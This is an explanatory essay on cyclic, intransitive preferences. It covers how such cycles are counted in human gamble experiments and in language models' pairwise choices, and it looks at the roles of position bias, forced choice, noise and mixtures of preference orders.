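Many people's choices did form a cycle, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The counts in Birnbaum (2020), *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, show that 59 of the 100 participants chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z in the first round, and nobody chose the predicted cycle. Coin tosses would give about 25 cycles, split evenly between the two directions, so choices on this set of gambles were intransitive more than twice as often as random ones would be.

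This was the most extreme of the 11 sets. Across all 11, participants made the same cycle in both rounds in 118 of 1,100 cases (10.7%). Someone choosing by coin toss would do so 1/32 of the time (3.1%), because the first round must form a cycle (probability 1/4) and the second must match it on all three pairs (probability 1/8).

Some of these repeated cycles could still be mistakes. Birnbaum assumes that each person has one true answer to each pair, the same in both rounds, but sometimes gives the wrong one. Each pair has its own error rate, estimated partly from how often people's answers differ between rounds. Under this model, 3 of the 11 sets contain convincing evidence of people with truly cyclic preferences, and an average of 18% of participants have the unpredicted cycle. The estimate for the extreme set is 51%, but it should be treated with some caution because the model fits that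 set badly and also assigns 37% of people to the predicted cycle, which no one repeated.

Older analyses used the percentage of participants who chose each gamble, but Birnbaum explains that these percentages can falsely suggest intransitive preferences or hide real ones. If three equal groups have different consistent orders, the majority choices can form a cycle, as in the committee example. If a third of participants have one cycle, a third have the opposite cycle and a third have a consistent order, the majority choices follow the consistent order, even though two thirds of participants are intransitive.

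The debate over whether noise explains intransitive choices is much older than this experiment. Amos Tversky reported systematic intransitivity in 1969, and in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found his data compatible with transitive preferences and random error. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani try to settle the debate with response times. People take longer over close decisions and make more errors in them, so cycles caused by noise should usually include a slow choice.

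The idea is first illustrated with two existing experiments in which people made the same choices repeatedly. A choice is classified as fast if the participant took less than their median time, and the preferred option is the one the participant chose more often.

| Data | Possible cycles | Share that occurred | Share of those with only fast choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Stober and colleagues | 95 | 20.6% | 54% |
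| Kalenscher and colleagues | 306 | 15.4% | 90% |

If speed had nothing to do with cycles, and the three choices in a cycle were independent, only about one cycle in eight would contain only fast choices. The observed share is higher, which is hard to explain by hesitation between nearly equal options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues develop a stricter criterion, which identifies a preference from choices and response times without assuming a particular form of noise, and conclude that a substantial part of the intransitivity is real. The argument depends on close decisions being slow, but a participant who quickly applies a rule of thumb, and sometimes misapplies it, would make fast errors.

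The cycles observed most often also suggest that people repeatedly accept slightly less money for a slightly better chance of winning, until the accumulated difference is large enough that they prefer the gamble they started with. Adding more gambles between the same two extremes would make each step smaller, which might give such people more opportunities to form a cycle.

### Cycles in the answers of language models

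Language models can answer thousands of comparisons, so researchers can give them much longer lists of options than they can give people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models decide which of two households needed housing help more, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) introduces a large collection of human judgements on long answers to questions, and also has models judge such answers in pairs.

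| Study | Options | Share of triples that are cyclic | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 states of the world | below 1% for the largest models | 25% |
| Pokharel and colleagues | 325 to 698 households or patients | 1.8% to 5.2% | 25% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | long answers | GPT-4o 4.7%, Llama-4 12.2%, Gemini-2.5 15.3% | 25% to 50% |

The second row lists shares of cyclic triples calculated from coefficients of consistence between 0.79 and 0.93. With hundreds of options, the share is close to (1 − coefficient) / 4.

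The chance level in the last row is uncertain because *LFQA-HP-1M* treats some triples as untestable. If answer B beats both A and C, the remaining comparison can't complete a cycle. Leaving out only these triples would raise the coin-toss rate from 1/4 to 1/3. Also leaving out triples in which B loses to both would raise it to 1/2, because the last coin toss alone would then decide whether there is a cycle. All three models are below chance at any of these rates, but a rate of 15.3% is more impressive if chance is 50% than if it is 25%.

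Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they chose. In one experiment the options were 200 questions in 20 separate sets of ten. Choosing by coin toss would produce an average of 30 cyclic triples out of 120 in each set. Models that scored higher on a general capability index had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Mazeika and colleagues had found the same trend for stated preferences.

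Pokharel and colleagues also tested the effect of the number of options. They took random subsets of their cases, from 10% of the list upwards, and found that the share of cyclic triples hardly changed. This follows from the method, because a random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole list, so the expected share is the same. The models also saw only two cases at a time, so the length of the list couldn't have influenced their answers.

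Random preference can be compared with a model in which options are evenly spaced on a scale and mistakes become exponentially rarer as the distance between two options grows. Each new option extends the scale, so most triples contain options that are far apart and easy to compare. The number of cyclic triples then grows only in proportion to n, and their share falls like 1/n². If new options instead fill in the same stretch of the scale, the reverse of removing options at random, the share stays level. Whether a real judge looks more consistent on a longer list therefore depends partly on which new options it includes.

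### How the questions affect the count

Many language models tend to favour either the first or the second option they are shown. If a model always picks the first option and the experimenter orders each pair at random, its answers are independent fair coin tosses, and a quarter of the triples will be cyclic on average. If the experimenter instead always puts the option that is earlier on a list first, the same model will have no cycles and will seem to prefer the options in list order. When the order is random, a model that follows a true order in 80% of comparisons and goes by position in the other 20% makes mistakes 10% of the time, so 9% of its triples are cyclic on average.

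Wang and colleagues randomised the order of each pair and found large position biases in several models. Without the most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles on the questions weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On tasks from various occupations, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Part of the improvement in coherence may therefore come from a decline in position bias. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all models because a model that chooses by position is incoherent anyway. That is reasonable as a description of the model's choices, but cycles caused by position bias are not evidence of how it values the tasks.

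Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that chooses only by position then picks each option half the time, so its position bias doesn't look like a preference. But anyone who wants to count cycles must still decide how to turn an even split into a preference for one option. If they draw one of the answers at random, that preference is decided by a coin toss, as it is in the random baseline.

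Forced choice can create cycles even when the underlying preferences are coherent. An agent who is indifferent between three options but must pick one from each pair may pick at random, and will then produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Suppose a judge sorts a long list into two equally large grades, always prefers the better grade, and tosses a coin to choose between options in the same grade. Only triples from a single grade can be cyclic. They make up a quarter of all triples, and on average a quarter of them are cyclic, so the overall cycle rate is 1/16, or 6.25%. With three equal grades it is 2.8%.

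These rates are similar to those of the language models. In the hospital data of Pokharel and colleagues, nurses had placed 442 of the 500 patients in just two of five levels of urgency. A judge who knew every patient's level, and tossed a coin between patients on the same level, would have 5.1% of triples in cycles. The three models had between 2.5% and 4.5%. They were far more consistent than coin tosses over the whole list, but only somewhat more consistent than a judge who sorts patients into the five levels and has no further opinion. (The prompts did allow the model to declare a tie, but the coefficient has no place for ties.)

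### Noise or several orders?

Ruling out coin tosses does not establish, for models or for people, whether the remaining inconsistency is noise around a single preference order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) test this directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven models about every pair within four sets of 50 options: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes. They used four wordings and presented each pair in both orders.

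Chawla and colleagues use as a baseline an agent who gives each option a fixed score, adds random noise from the same distribution to every score, and picks the option with the higher total. If such an agent picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must pick x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. They measure how far the answers fall short of this condition and compare the shortfall with that of simulated noise around a single ranking. They reject the single ranking in nearly all cases. The violations remain within answers to one wording and one order of presentation.

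A model can violate this condition without its usual choices forming a cycle. For example, a model that picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z 80% of the time violates the condition, but its usual choices follow the order x, y, z. The result therefore can't be compared with the 25% cycle rate for coin tosses.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds several consistent orders and draws one for each answer. Rubinstein and Segal also analysed this procedure and found that it produces a cycle among three options at most 1/3 of the time. The maximum occurs with three equally likely orders that rotate the options. Each option then beats the next with probability 2/3, so the two possible cycles have probabilities 8/27 and 1/27, which add up to 1/3.

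A mixture of orders often predicted answers to new pairs better than a single order did. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one order, so mixing can't explain the violations there. Unequal noise could also cause violations. For example, if y is always worth 1, z is always worth 0.5, and x is worth 2 on average but varies widely, the agent always picks y over z and usually picks x over y, but sometimes picks z over x. This violates the condition even though there is no second order. Mazeika and colleagues' model gives each option its own amount of noise, so the test does not rule it out.
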